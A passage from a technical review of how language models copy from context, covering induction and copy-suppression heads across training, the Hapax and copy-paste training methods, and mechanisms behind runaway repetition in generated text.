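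When their token heads were ablated, models asked to copy text paraphrased it instead of quoting it. Without its top 32 token heads, Llama-2-7B changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines", dropped the phrase "not without pleasure" and moved another phrase to the end of the sentence. Llama-3-8B, given a short Python loop that collects every second item of a list, wrote a one-line expression intended to do the same. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain injury. One patient read "canary" aloud as "parrot", with access to the word's meaning but not its letters.

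These are selected examples, and the researchers chose 32 because ablating too many heads stopped the models from copying at all. The examples show that damage to token copying can cause paraphrase, but not how often it does. They also suggest a possible reason larger models correct "prios". If concept heads represent the misspelled word by its intended meaning, they will promote "priors", and only the token heads will preserve the mistake. The word lists contained no misspellings, so this explanation is untested. A test could ablate concept heads on the Resisting Correction prompts and check whether the models then leave the errors in.

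## Training studies: how copying and suppression develop

Experiments on a finished model can show that one head copies and another suppresses copying, but not which developed first or what in the training text produced them. To find out, researchers compare checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training) or change the training. In these experiments, saying that a model "should" copy or suppress copying mostly means that doing so improves its predictions.

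### Early models prefer the repeated name

Dahiya and Blondin tested the public checkpoints of three Pythia models on repeated-name sentences like the one about John and Mary, where "John" is the right answer. At the start of training, the models chose between the two names at random, and then they did worse than random. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model gave "John" a higher logit than "Mary" in 31.7% of such sentences. The low point was 29.3% for the 410-million-parameter model and 36.3% for the 1-billion-parameter model. All three later chose the right name almost every time.

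The smallest model's loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000, so a researcher who watched only the average loss would have missed the problem.

The dip also appeared in nine other 160-million-parameter models, which differed in random seed, data order or starting weights. All nine fell below 50%, with an average low of 27.7%. With new names and sentence templates, the original model scored 34.2% at its low point. On 34 hand-written sentences with more varied wording, it got one right.

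At this stage, the model rarely predicts either name. Its top prediction is another word in 98.7% of sentences, and on average it gives the repeated name a probability of 2.4% and the right name 1.2%. A simple cache of recent words would produce the same two-to-one ratio, because it would count "Mary" twice and "John" once. The match could be a coincidence, but another result is also consistent with a cache. Dahiya and Blondin tested whether two mentions raise a name's logit by more than the sum of their separate effects, and found that they raise it by less. The same would happen with a cache, because the first mention raises a name's probability from almost zero and the second only doubles it.

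### The heads that copy the wrong name

To find what caused the preference for "Mary", the researchers replaced the output of each attention head, one at a time. They selected the heads whose replacement raised the correct name's probability and its lead over both the repeated name and a name absent from the sentence. In the 160-million-parameter model, 21 of 144 heads met these criteria.

They then replaced the outputs of all the selected heads at the last word with averages from sentences in which no name repeats. They used averages because an output from a single sentence would have carried information about that sentence's names, which could itself have changed the answer. The replacement raised the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one by 0.80 in the smallest model, 0.29 in the middle one and 0.38 in the largest, so the heads had been pushing the models towards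 the wrong name.

As a control, Dahiya and Blondin assembled 200 other sets of heads from the same layers, matched for where they attended and how strongly they wrote. In the 160-million-parameter model, replacing these sets changed the logit difference by between −0.02 and 0.06, compared with 1.09 for the selected heads on the same sentences. The result was much less clear in another model of this size that they trained themselves, where the selected heads had an effect of 0.319 and the best matched set 0.316.

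A name-swap test showed that the selected heads copy the name encoded in their value vectors. The researchers left the sentence unchanged but replaced these heads' value vectors at the first "Mary" with those from a sentence that had a different name there. In the 160-million-parameter model, Mary's logit fell by 2.03 and the substituted name's logit rose by 2.26. The shifts were smaller in the other models but went in the same direction. If the heads had only detected that a name was repeated, the swap would not have raised the new name's logit.

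### Transplanting a finished head into an early model

Dahiya and Blondin next looked in each finished model for the head that did most to favour the right name over the repeated one. At the last word, this head in the 160-million-parameter model directs 93% of its attention to the second "Mary", and it lowers the logit for "Mary". Earlier in training, when the model performed worst, the same head directed less than 1% of its attention there and had almost no direct effect on the logit. A thousand steps later, as performance recovered, the attention had risen to 85%.

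The timing suggests that the head caused the recovery but doesn't prove it. The researchers therefore copied the head's final weights into the model at its low point and changed no other weights. The early model then ran normally, and the transplanted head used whatever information the early layers supplied.

| Parameters | Logit difference at the low point | With the transplanted head | Finished model | Share of the gap closed | Accuracy before and after the transplant |
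|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −0.75 | 0.85 | 3.79 | 35% | 32% → 69% |
| 410 million | −0.70 | 1.88 | 3.09 | 68% | 29% → 89% |
| 1 billion | −0.54 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 41% | 36% → 81% |

Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 11% of the gap, so using weights from the finished model is not enough by itself. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 in the smallest model raised accuracy only to 36%, so the head was not simply doing the right thing too weakly. The success of the transplant suggests that the early layers already held much of the information needed to find the repeated name, and that the model had not yet learned a head that used it.

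The transplant shows that the head's learned weights were enough to reverse an earlier mistake, which an ablation could not show. But those weights did not account for all of the recovery. Removing the head from the finished 160-million-parameter model reduced the logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13 but left accuracy at 78%. In the 410-million-parameter model, transplanting the suppressing head together with eight heads that promote the right name closed 88% of the gap.

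A component's role can also reverse during training. At the low point, replacing the smallest model's residual stream at the second "Mary" with random noise improved the logit difference by 0.92, but the same replacement did severe damage in the finished model. The selected copying heads in the smallest model also went from harmful to useful, and studying only the finished model would not reveal that they had once caused errors.

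### Why copying might come first

Dahiya and Blondin say they do not know why copying develops before suppression. Suppression may be useful only once the model already copies, or the order may come from the training data. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to change the data, or alter how copying develops during training and measure the effect on suppression.

They did show that the data alone can cause a dip. They trained tiny transformers on sequences of three symbols. Usually all three symbols differed and the answer was the last one, but when the third symbol repeated the first, the answer was the middle one. Between 90% and 98% of the examples followed the ordinary rule. In all ten runs, accuracy on the exceptions fell below chance at some point during training.

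Log loss explains why this might happen. Suppose 95% of examples follow the ordinary rule and the model can't yet tell which ones do. It minimizes its loss by giving the last symbol a probability of 95% every time, which makes it wrong on nearly every exception. It can do better only after learning to detect the repetition. Pythia may have gone through something similar, but in this task "copying" means only predicting the final symbol, without searching the context.

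In another experiment, the researchers trained small GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia text and replaced some of the training sequences with sentences containing a repeated name. They tested the models on names from those sentences and on new names.

| Share of sequences replaced | Early accuracy on new names | Final accuracy on new names | Final accuracy on familiar names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Below chance | 28.3% | 21.7% |
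| 5% | Fell to 45.7% | 90.3% | 100% |
| 15% | Fell to 46.7% | 91.0% | 100% |
| 30% | No dip below chance | 75.7% | 100% |

The model trained without added sentences ended up preferring the repeated name. Two small models trained only on web text also favoured it on average for long stretches of training, and neither developed a strong preference for the right name. Models can therefore learn harmful copying from ordinary text without learning to correct it, at least when they are this small. When 30% of the sequences were replaced, the exceptions were common enough to prevent a dip, but the model did less well on names that had not appeared in those exceptions.

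### When suppression becomes a habit

Training data can also make a model suppress copying too readily. In one experiment, very small attention-only transformers learned to predict 24-letter sequences, each a random block of six letters repeated four times (ABCDEFABCDEF and so on). In most blocks, a letter that has just appeared does not return for several places, and the models learned this as a general rule. The direct path from input to output lowered the logit of the current letter, and some heads lowered the logits of the last few letters.

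The suppression rule fails on blocks such as AABBCC, where each letter occurs twice in a row. Average loss rose from 1.24 nats on random sequences to 2.31 on these sequences in a one-layer model modified to allow induction, and from 1.40 to 2.31 in a two-layer model. By the second block, the context has shown that A follows A, so a better predictor would stop suppressing the repeat. But only about one random block in 17,576 has this pattern, so training hardly penalised the mistake.

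The two models had also learned different copying rules despite their similar average losses. A string that contains two different blocks, such as XYZRSTABCDEF, exposes the difference. After this string, the two-layer model predicted XYZRST and had a loss of 6.42 nats when ABCDEF came instead. The one-layer model assigned a slightly higher probability to ABCDEF, with a loss of 0.73 nats if that block came next and 0.99 if XYZRST did.

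Such heads may be less useful in a real language model, because ruling out three arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 barely improves a guess, while ruling out three of 26 letters improves it noticeably. Suppression can help with a large vocabulary if it targets tokens the model already predicts strongly, as the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 Small does.

### Training without a reward for copying

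If the training data determines how much a model copies, removing the reward for copying should change the heads that form. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training two models with a billion parameters each, one normally and the other with a method they call Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Hapax excludes a token from the loss if the same token has already followed the same preceding token earlier in the context. For example, if "Dursleys" is a single token, it doesn't count towards the loss the second time "The Dursleys" appears, though the model still reads it. Hapax excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss.

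Hapax trains the model to avoid exact copies, which goes further than withholding a reward for them. Once "Dursleys" has followed "The", the loss excludes every later case where it does so. On the tokens that still count, a rule that predicts B after A B … A is therefore always wrong, so the best probability to assign to the copied token is zero.

When the models had to repeat a sequence of 25 random tokens, the Hapax model's accuracy was 66% lower than the normal model's. Its accuracy at repeating Wikipedia passages declined during training. In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, while only one did in the Hapax model. Six of the ten highest-scoring Hapax heads lowered the logit of the correct token, as anti-induction heads do, compared with two in the normal model.

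Hapax changes only which tokens count towards the loss, so its results are good causal evidence that training incentives affect whether a head that finds a match copies it or suppresses it. They also support the theory that suppressing heads form to correct unhelpful copying. But in Hapax, copying is wrong for every token that counts towards the loss, whereas in ordinary text it is often right.

### What survives when copying is weak

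Sahin and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models need induction heads to learn other tasks from worked examples. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo", which it can't copy from the prompt. The two models' results differed significantly on 22 such tasks, and the Hapax model did better on 13 of them. When the researchers removed worked examples that had the same answer as the question, the Hapax model did better on 26 of the 28 tasks with significant differences.

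*In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025), an earlier version, shows the pattern more clearly in its results for individual tasks. The table gives accuracy after five worked examples.

| Task | Normal model | Hapax model |
|---|---|---|
| Name a country's capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Change a verb from present to past | 54.6% | 78.8% |
| Change a noun from singular to plural | 62.0% | 77.1% |
| Label a text's sentiment | 64.1% | 15.8% |
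| Label a news story's topic | 34.5% | 7.4% |
| Name a person's instrument | 23.7% | 1.4% |

The Hapax model did badly on tasks that reuse a few labels across many questions. In sentiment classification, a prompt with several labelled texts has usually already shown the right label, so the model must repeat it to answer correctly. The Hapax model may have identified a text's sentiment and still avoided repeating the label. Among tasks where the model must take its answer from the prompt, it did worse on all but one of the tasks that showed a significant difference.

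A stricter version of Hapax also ignored repeats of very similar tokens, such as "National" with and without a leading space. This excluded 52.5% of tokens from the loss and reduced random repetition by 89%. The model beat the normal model on only 7 of 24 tasks, and on 16 of 26 when the examples didn't contain the answer. Its weaker performance is probably partly because the stricter rule discards useful training signal along with the copying.

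Olsson and colleagues measure learning from context by comparing the loss at the 500th and 50th tokens. On this measure, the normal model improved suddenly, while the Hapax model got worse even as it learned the tasks. When Sahin and colleagues kept only samples in which copying could predict neither token, the normal model improved gradually and the difference between the two models was not significant. The sudden improvement on ordinary text therefore mostly reflects copying.

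The remaining tasks may still need some pattern matching, because Hapax weakened it without removing it. Some of the remaining matching may come from the random starting weights. The researchers took activations carrying information about preceding tokens from an early layer of the normal model at step 5,000 and inserted them into an untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among the strongest matchers at the end of normal training. Models need information about the preceding token for other purposes, such as joining fragments of a word, so some heads can start to match patterns even when training doesn't reward copying.

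Sahin and colleagues cite two other studies that link repetition in training data to what models learn from context. Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found that repeated data made new abilities emerge sooner. Chan and colleagues (2022) found that learning from context emerged when a few items in the data were very common and many were rare.

### Giving the model a separate component for copying

In FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of training text, about 60% of tokens have already appeared in the preceding context of up to 4,000 tokens. This is much higher than the share that Hapax excluded, partly because a single repeated token counts here, whereas Hapax requires a repeated pair. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, built models with a dedicated component for such repeats. It works alongside the unembedding, after the last layer:

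1. The component forms a query from the current position and a key from each position in the context. A softmax over their matches gives every position a weight.
2. It adds up the weights of positions that hold the same token. The totals form a probability distribution, p_copy, over tokens in the context.
3. The model mixes this distribution with its ordinary prediction, p_vocab:

p(t) = (1 − λ) p_vocab(t) + λ p_copy(t), where λ = c(1 − s).

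The model sets how much to copy in two stages. First, it assigns probability c to an extra vocabulary entry that stands for "copy" and never appears in any text. The copying component can then reduce this share by putting weight s on an option that stands for "nothing suitable here". Copying supplies a fraction λ = c(1 − s) of the final probability, so if c is 0.6 and s is 0.25, λ is 0.45. The model learns both decisions from the ordinary next-token loss, without labels for which tokens to copy.

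In a trained model with 135 million parameters, c averaged 0.21 and s averaged 0.57, which made λ about 0.09. In larger models, c rose and s fell over the course of long documents. Kuhn's cache also mixed two predictions, but with a fixed weight. When Godey and Artzi added a cache to already trained models without retraining them, the best weight for it was at most 0.002, so the cache was nearly useless.

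The component can raise the probability of tokens in the context, but it can't suppress a specific one. A higher λ shrinks all the ordinary predictions by the same factor. If the model should avoid "Beijing", its ordinary layers must still lower that logit, and the component must not raise the token's probability again.

### Fewer induction heads, but better copying

Godey and Artzi tested models with 1.7 billion parameters on 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens. Models with the copying component had 4 heads with an induction score above 0.3, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. The component seems to do work that many heads would otherwise do.

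The models with the component still copied better. When some or all layers could attend to the whole text, these models predicted repeated sequences almost perfectly at every length tested. An ordinary model with full attention had a loss of 13.8 nats per token when a sequence of 1,024 random tokens repeated. Giving every token in the vocabulary equal probability would give a loss of 10.8, so the model was confidently predicting wrong tokens. The number of induction heads is therefore a poor guide to how well a model copies.

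Most of the component's benefit for ordinary prediction comes from its effect on training. During training, the error at the output must travel back to the earlier layers. In these small models, the unembedding compresses errors for tens of thousands of tokens into a few hundred numbers, and by Godey and Artzi's measure it loses more than 99% of the signal's size. The copying component has one score for each position in the context, which gives the error a wider path back.

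Two experiments on 135-million-parameter models tested this explanation. The first stopped the component's errors from reaching the earlier layers. The component's improvement in loss shrank from 0.031 nats to 0.008, and the average value of c fell to 0.046. The second trained models to predict single bytes, which have only 256 possible values, so the output layer no longer compresses the errors. These models still used the copying component, but it didn't reduce their loss. Both results suggest that much of the gain in ordinary models comes from better-trained layers. Consistent with this, the larger models with the component also improved on tokens they hardly copied.

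### From small models to larger ones

Larger Pythia models also show the early preference for the repeated name. At step 2,000, accuracy was 32.3% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 42.0% in the 12-billion-parameter model. In both, replacing the residual stream at the second mention helped at that step but did harm by the end of training. Dahiya and Blondin traced the copying and suppressing heads in detail only in models of up to a billion parameters, however.

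The order of development seems to carry over between models better than the identity of the heads. In two GPT-2 models trained at Stanford, different heads ended up doing most of the suppression. Each had almost no effect at step 1,500, when both models preferred the repeated name. By the end of training, replacing the head lowered the logit difference by 1.93 in one model and 1.51 in the other. Dahiya and Blondin also cite *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* by Tigges and colleagues (2024), which found that the roles of heads can stay stable across training and model size even when different heads fill them.

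A similar dip occurs in a task that requires copying the right answer from the prompt. The prompt gives the capital of one country and then of another, and the model must repeat the first capital. Accuracy fell from 56.7% at step 512 to 8.3% at step 3,000, then recovered to 91.7%. A head that suppresses the competing answer had little effect during the dip but a large effect by the end. On subject–verb agreement, by contrast, replacing the misleading noun's activation had a small positive effect throughout training, so not every task goes through a reversal.

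These experiments provide little evidence about when a model should copy to follow a user's instructions. After Godey and Artzi trained their 1.7-billion-parameter models to follow instructions, the versions with a copying component averaged 1.2 to 5.1 points higher on tests of mathematics, coding and instruction following. But those averages do not separate requests to copy from requests to avoid repetition.

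## Observation of free generation: text that repeats without end

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave a model some text and measured its next prediction. When a model writes freely, each token it picks joins the context for the next one, so one copied phrase can lead to another. Sometimes the model repeats the same words until it reaches a length limit, a failure known as runaway repetition.

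Whether a model should repeat itself here depends on whether "should" refers to accurate prediction or to what the user wants. If a page contains the same sentence ten times in a row, an eleventh is a good prediction, but hardly any user wants that page unless they asked for it. Below, "should" refers to what the user wants except where prediction is mentioned.

### How a loop feeds itself

Holtzman and colleagues described endless repetition in generated text in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020). In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), Xu and colleagues studied self-reinforcement, in which each repetition of a sentence makes the model more likely to repeat it again.

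Even an ideal predictor can reinforce its own repetitions. With five possible tokens, D'Angelo and colleagues' ideal predictor for random Markov chains assigns a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 5) to a continuation that has followed the same context n times without exception, or 33% after one occurrence. If this predictor generates the text itself by greedy decoding, always picking the most likely token, it repeats the continuation it has already seen. This raises the continuation's probability to 43%, then to 50%, and so on without end. The calculation counts the predictor's own choices as evidence about the source of the text, although they contain no new information about it.

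If the predictor instead samples from its probabilities, it can escape. After one occurrence, the chance that it makes the same choice ten more times in a row is

(2/6) × (3/7) × … × (11/15) ≈ 0.4%.

After ten occurrences, the chance of ten more is about 9%. Escape becomes less likely the longer the loop has lasted.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, as a remedy. It samples from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. This removes unlikely tokens while leaving some variety. But once a loop has raised the probability of its next token to 95%, a nucleus with p = 0.9 contains only that token, and sampling becomes greedy.

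Greedy decoding remains common because it gives the same output every time. When researchers used it to have Pythia models continue ordinary passages from the Pile, the text ended up repeating in 98.9% of cases for the 70-million-parameter model, 82.5% for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 83.1% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. This fits the common view that small models repeat more, but the largest model did no better than the middle one. All three are base models from one family, not trained to follow instructions.

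### Loops from patterned prompts and loops from ordinary text

The same researchers asked whether all loops have the same cause. They compared the loops Pythia-1.4B produced after ordinary text with those it produced after prompts designed to make it copy.

| | Prompt that calls for copying | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Low at first, with a sharp rise around the second cycle | High from the early cycles |
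| Attention heads | A few heads, strongly active | Many heads across the network |
| Development in training | Heads specialise gradually | Appears early, with no defined circuit |

In ordinary text, the heads attended disproportionately to tokens that carry little information. The researchers suggest that the model repeats itself when it can't retrieve anything relevant from the context.

The loops also responded differently to top-p sampling. When a copying prompt already contained several cycles, the loop stayed close to the one from greedy decoding, even at high p. After ordinary text, sampling usually changed the repeated words without ending the loop, which is of little use to a reader.

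*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes repetition driven by a pattern in the context as relying on a late-developing circuit that operates with high confidence. This matches the later cycles in Pythia-1.4B but not the beginning, where confidence was low. By the later cycles, the model was confident after both kinds of prompt, and the activity of the heads had become more alike. The difference may therefore lie mainly in how a loop starts, since after a few repetitions ordinary text has become a patterned prompt too.

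In the smallest Pythia model, the same two heads dominated in both conditions, so separate mechanisms may develop only in larger models. The results for the 6.9-billion-parameter model are harder to interpret because the researchers ran it at reduced numerical precision.

When a copying prompt led to a loop, some heads pushed against repetition more strongly as it continued. Copy-suppressing heads would do this, since they respond to a confident prediction of a token already in the context. But the researchers call the role of the heads they observed uncertain. If those heads do suppress copying, they were too weak to end the loops.

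### Do induction heads drive the loops?

Induction heads are an obvious possible cause of these loops, because every cycle gives them another exact match. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* that induction heads cause loops by coming to dominate the output. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* summarises the theory by saying that these heads dominate the logits and suppress other heads' contributions, and the entropy of the next-token probabilities collapses. The proposed remedy is to scale down the induction heads' output.

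Layer normalisation is one possible mechanism, because a large output from an induction head would increase the factor that divides every other head's contribution. The theory deserves some caution because a newer version of the paper has been withdrawn.

An experiment posted on an online forum suggests the opposite. An independent researcher removed the six strongest induction heads from GPT-2 Small and measured how often tokens recurred within windows of about 20 tokens. This local repetition rate rose by 0.307 on average. Removing six other heads lowered it by 0.017. In one example, the intact model continued "The capital of India is" with "home", while the altered model repeated "India". GPT-2 Medium showed a smaller increase.

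The post also reports that restoring the original activations undid 96.5% of the increase. This adds little to the evidence from the comparison with other heads, because undoing an ablation should restore the original behaviour whatever the ablated heads do.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* reports a different result for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers collected 100 greedily generated texts that had fallen into loops, then removed attention heads starting at the point where each loop began. Removing the top 3% of induction heads, or 31 of 1,024, sharply reduced the number of repetitive texts, but removing more brought repetition back. In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, removing three to five heads increased repetition the most, and removing more increased it less.

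Both results can be right because the experiments measured different kinds of repetition. The Llama experiment looked for long cycles, which require the model to find its place in an earlier passage, something induction heads do well. The GPT-2 experiment counted any token that recurred nearby. A model without induction heads can still repeat tokens this way by copying a plausible word from the prompt, as GPT-2 did with "India". Removing induction heads could therefore make long loops rarer and short-range repetition more common.

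The models and starting points differ too. The Llama experiment removed heads only when a loop was about to form, whereas the GPT-2 experiment compared ordinary continuations. Removing random heads also reduced Llama's loops to some extent, perhaps because any disturbance can change which tokens greedy decoding selects. To settle the matter, researchers would need to apply both measures to the same model.

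### Neurons that become active during repetition

Attention heads find the earlier text, but MLP neurons may help turn a match into a loop. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for such neurons in Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, Llama-3.2-3B and a Japanese model with 1.8 billion parameters. From each model, they collected 1,000 texts in which the same ten tokens appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. They defined the start of the loop as the second appearance of the repeated sequence.

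For each neuron n, they then calculated

Δ_n = (average activity in the 30 tokens after the start) − (average activity in the 30 tokens before).

Only a small number of neurons had very high values. In Gemma-2B, the activity of the top four kept rising as the text repeated. In all four models, the last layer had the most of these "repetition neurons", with a smaller peak in the middle layers.

A high Δ_n shows only that a neuron responds to repetition. The neuron could promote the loop, detect it without affecting it, or counteract it. The entropy neuron that Stolfo and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Small also responded to repeated text, and it made the model less certain. Telling these roles apart requires an intervention.

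Hiraoka and Inui therefore set the repetition neurons to zero from the start of the loop in 100 new texts per model. This reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or up to 35% with the best settings. Switching off random neurons had less effect. Most texts still repeated, so these neurons are at most part of the cause.

They also added 1.0 to the neurons' activity while models were writing texts that had not repeated. This made more of the texts fall into loops than adding 1.0 to random neurons did, although random neurons also caused many loops. In one text about kitchen sinks, Gemma-2B finished its sentence and then began copying sentences it had written before the intervention. This suggests that the neurons make the model more likely to copy earlier text, rather than making it favour words that are easy to repeat.

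In Gemma-2B, layers with many repetition neurons also tended to have many induction heads, but the two did not match well in the Pythia and Llama models. Some repetition neurons in earlier layers were instead near heads that attend to previous copies of the current token. These heads could detect that text is repeating without finding what comes next.

### Steering features towards repetition

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so other researchers use sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to represent a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large set. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched for features that cause repetition in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

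They began with prompts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack Jack Jack" and measured how much each layer favoured another "Jack" over "Jackson". Middle and final layers contributed most. In those layers, they strengthened one feature at a time while the model answered questions, and scored the answers with

R = Σ f_i^w (over words with f_i > 1) / Σ f_i^w (over all words),

where f_i is the number of times word i appears and w is a weight. They called a feature a repetition feature if strengthening it raised R to 0.4 or more.

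The table gives average scores for one late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with interventions on all the repetition features found there.

| Questions | Unaltered | Other features strengthened | Repetition features strengthened | Repetition features weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for varied lists | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Academic questions | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Everyday factual questions | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

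Repetition increased when the researchers strengthened these features, partly because they had selected the features for that effect. The decrease in repetition when they weakened the features is more informative, but it was clear only for lists, where the model had repeated itself most before any change.

R also counts single words, so a text full of "the" scores higher than one with a richer vocabulary, even if it contains no loop. This is a serious limitation for lists, because a well-formed list may repeat the same grammatical frame in every entry, and R doesn't distinguish this from naming the same city twice.

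Many of the features that appeared in more than one set of questions related to names, times or mathematics. Strengthening a feature for names may make the model keep writing names and repeat them because few suitable ones are available. In that case, the feature represents a topic, and repetition is a side effect. Yao and colleagues describe a similar effect with a feature for political campaigns, which they did not class as a repetition feature. When they strengthened it, the model consistently mentioned presidents.

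Ordinary sampling often worked nearly as well as weakening the features. On list questions, Gemma-2-2B scored 0.28 with greedy decoding, 0.14 with top-p sampling and 0.13 with the features weakened. Weakening the features had a larger advantage over sampling on academic questions, where the scores were 0.22, 0.17 and 0.10 respectively. It also raised perplexity on the list questions from 8.5 to 17.2, but the writing did not necessarily get worse, because repetitive text is easy to predict and ending a loop should raise perplexity.

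### What it costs to remove the components

A model that can't detect patterns also can't learn from examples in its prompt. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* measured this effect in Llama-3.1-8B with simple classification tasks. In one, the prompt labels sequences such as X H X H as "Foo" and sequences such as Z E W F as "Bar", and the model must label a new sequence. The other tasks used different letter patterns or pairs of words from fixed categories.

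The researchers removed either 250 repetition neurons from the first, middle or last fifth of the model's layers, or the top 3% of induction heads. The table shows how the model's accuracy in labelling patterned inputs changed across five tasks, with ten worked examples in the prompt. The last column shows the change in BLEU for translations into English. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference, on a 100-point scale.

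| Components removed | Patterned inputs labelled correctly (percentage points) | Translation (BLEU points) |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition neurons, early layers | −1.7 to +0.5 | – |
| Repetition neurons, middle layers | −7.0 to −1.5 | −0.8 to +0.2 |
| Repetition neurons, late layers | −68.0 to −38.0 | −12.0 to −3.6 |
| Induction heads | −77.1 to −53.1 | – |

The drop for patterned inputs overstates how much ability the model lost. Without its induction heads, the model became better at labelling inputs without a pattern, which suggests that it was also less inclined to answer "Foo". On the X H X H task, accuracy fell by 76.7 points for patterned inputs and rose by 14.5 for the others. Since the two types were equally common, overall accuracy still fell substantially, by about 31 points.

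Removing the repetition neurons in the late layers reduced loops by up to 40%, but made classification and translation much worse. The researchers recommend removing those in the middle layers instead, which also made loops less common. On a sentiment test with five worked examples, this left the score almost unchanged, at 0.896 compared with 0.889.

The translation results show that this intervention does little harm, but they don't show that it makes translations less repetitive. The proportion of distinct word pairs in the output should rise if repetition falls, but it dropped slightly, by 0.003 to 0.005. The tasks also didn't include exact quotation, so it is unknown whether the intervention makes the model worse at copying on request.

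### The data or the network

Researchers also disagree about why models develop this tendency. Fu and colleagues (2021) attributed it to the statistics of language. They argued that loops form around words with high "inflow", which is the sum of the probabilities of moving to a word from each possible preceding word.

Stronger evidence supports a different explanation, that repetition in the training text leads to repetition in the output. Researchers trained GPT-2 models on parts of five datasets sorted by how repetitive they were, and found a strong correlation between repetition in the training text and in the models' output. They then blocked attention to repeated words during training, and the models repeated themselves less, which is causal evidence for the explanation. But the models had similar architectures, so the experiments provide little evidence about how much other features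 of a model matter.

In September 2026, Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 independently trained models. The test starts with two random tokens and repeatedly adds the most likely next token, but lets the model see only the last two:

x_{t+1} = argmax_x p(x | x_{t−1}, x_t).

For each of 96 random starts, the test records whether the text ends up repeating a single token forever. The table gives the results for four models of similar size, all trained on the Pile. RWKV and Mamba are recurrent models, not transformers.

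| Model | Starts that end in one token repeating forever | Starts that end at the model's most common endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 5% | 46% |
| RWKV-4-169M | 0% | 47% |
| Mamba-130M | 0% | 57% |

All four models tend to converge on one token, but only Pythia stays on it. The difference between Pythia and GPT-Neo, both transformers from the same laboratory, persisted in larger versions, so training data and size alone don't determine this behaviour. The models also differ in their tokenizers, training schedules and other details, and Vera Zúñiga doesn't claim to know which of these is responsible.

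The test is much less informative about runaway repetition in practice. A fixed vocabulary has finitely many token pairs, and each pair always leads to the same next pair, so every start eventually enters a cycle. A model that scores 0% still loops, but its cycles contain more than one token. The result also depends on the short window. When the models could see the last 16 tokens, single-token endings disappeared in four of six models, and nine tokens of preceding text were enough to change the results greatly. Vera Zúñiga acknowledges these limits and says that the comparison can't refute experiments that change the training data.

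A test with Pythia models trained on a version of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed was inconclusive. Single-token endings made up 43% of cases, compared with 46% for models trained on the ordinary Pile. The deduplicated Pile is smaller, so training went through it about one and a half times, which reintroduced some of the repetition that deduplication had removed.

The comparison weakens the inflow theory. The most common endpoint had above-average inflow for a word of its frequency in only one of 13 models. These endpoints seemed to have high inflow at first, but common words in general do too.

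Part of the dispute arises because "repetition" has two meanings. A document can repeat its own phrases, or a model can be trained on the same document many times. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* studies repeated phrases and finds that the frequency and reliability of repeated word pairs strongly affect whether induction heads form. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) studies repeated training data and finds that models that overfit to it have weaker induction heads and are worse at copying. In one two-layer model, a head that had apparently memorised fixed associations seemed to have replaced the induction head entirely.

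The two sides are compatible, since training data can cause repetition only by changing the network. Sahin and colleagues showed this directly with their Hapax method. When repeats no longer counted towards the loss, fewer heads copied and more suppressed copies. Repetition can also come from how a model is run, even if its training data and weights stay the same. *Context Tokens are Anchors* reports that caching, which speeds up generation by reusing earlier computations, often introduces repetition in diffusion-based models that handle both text and images.

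### When a model repeats a step of its reasoning

Models that write out intermediate reasoning can also get stuck returning to the same step, such as checking a calculation again and again. This is context copying only if the model repeats the step *because* it already appears in the text.

Suppose a model has reached a difficult point in a proof. It assigns 30% probability to rechecking its last step and 10% to each of seven ways to continue. Greedy decoding always chooses the check, even though the seven continuations total 70%. If the check turns up nothing new, the probabilities stay the same and greedy decoding chooses the check again. The loop would form even if the model had no access to its earlier checks.

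The sampling temperature T affects how often this happens. The logits are divided by T, so each probability is raised to the power 1/T and then rescaled. In this example, the chance of another check is 30% at T = 1, 56% at T = 0.5 and 92% at T = 0.25. The chance of ten checks in a row is 44% at T = 0.25, compared with about six in a million at T = 1. A higher temperature makes the loop less likely but doesn't help the model find the right way to continue.

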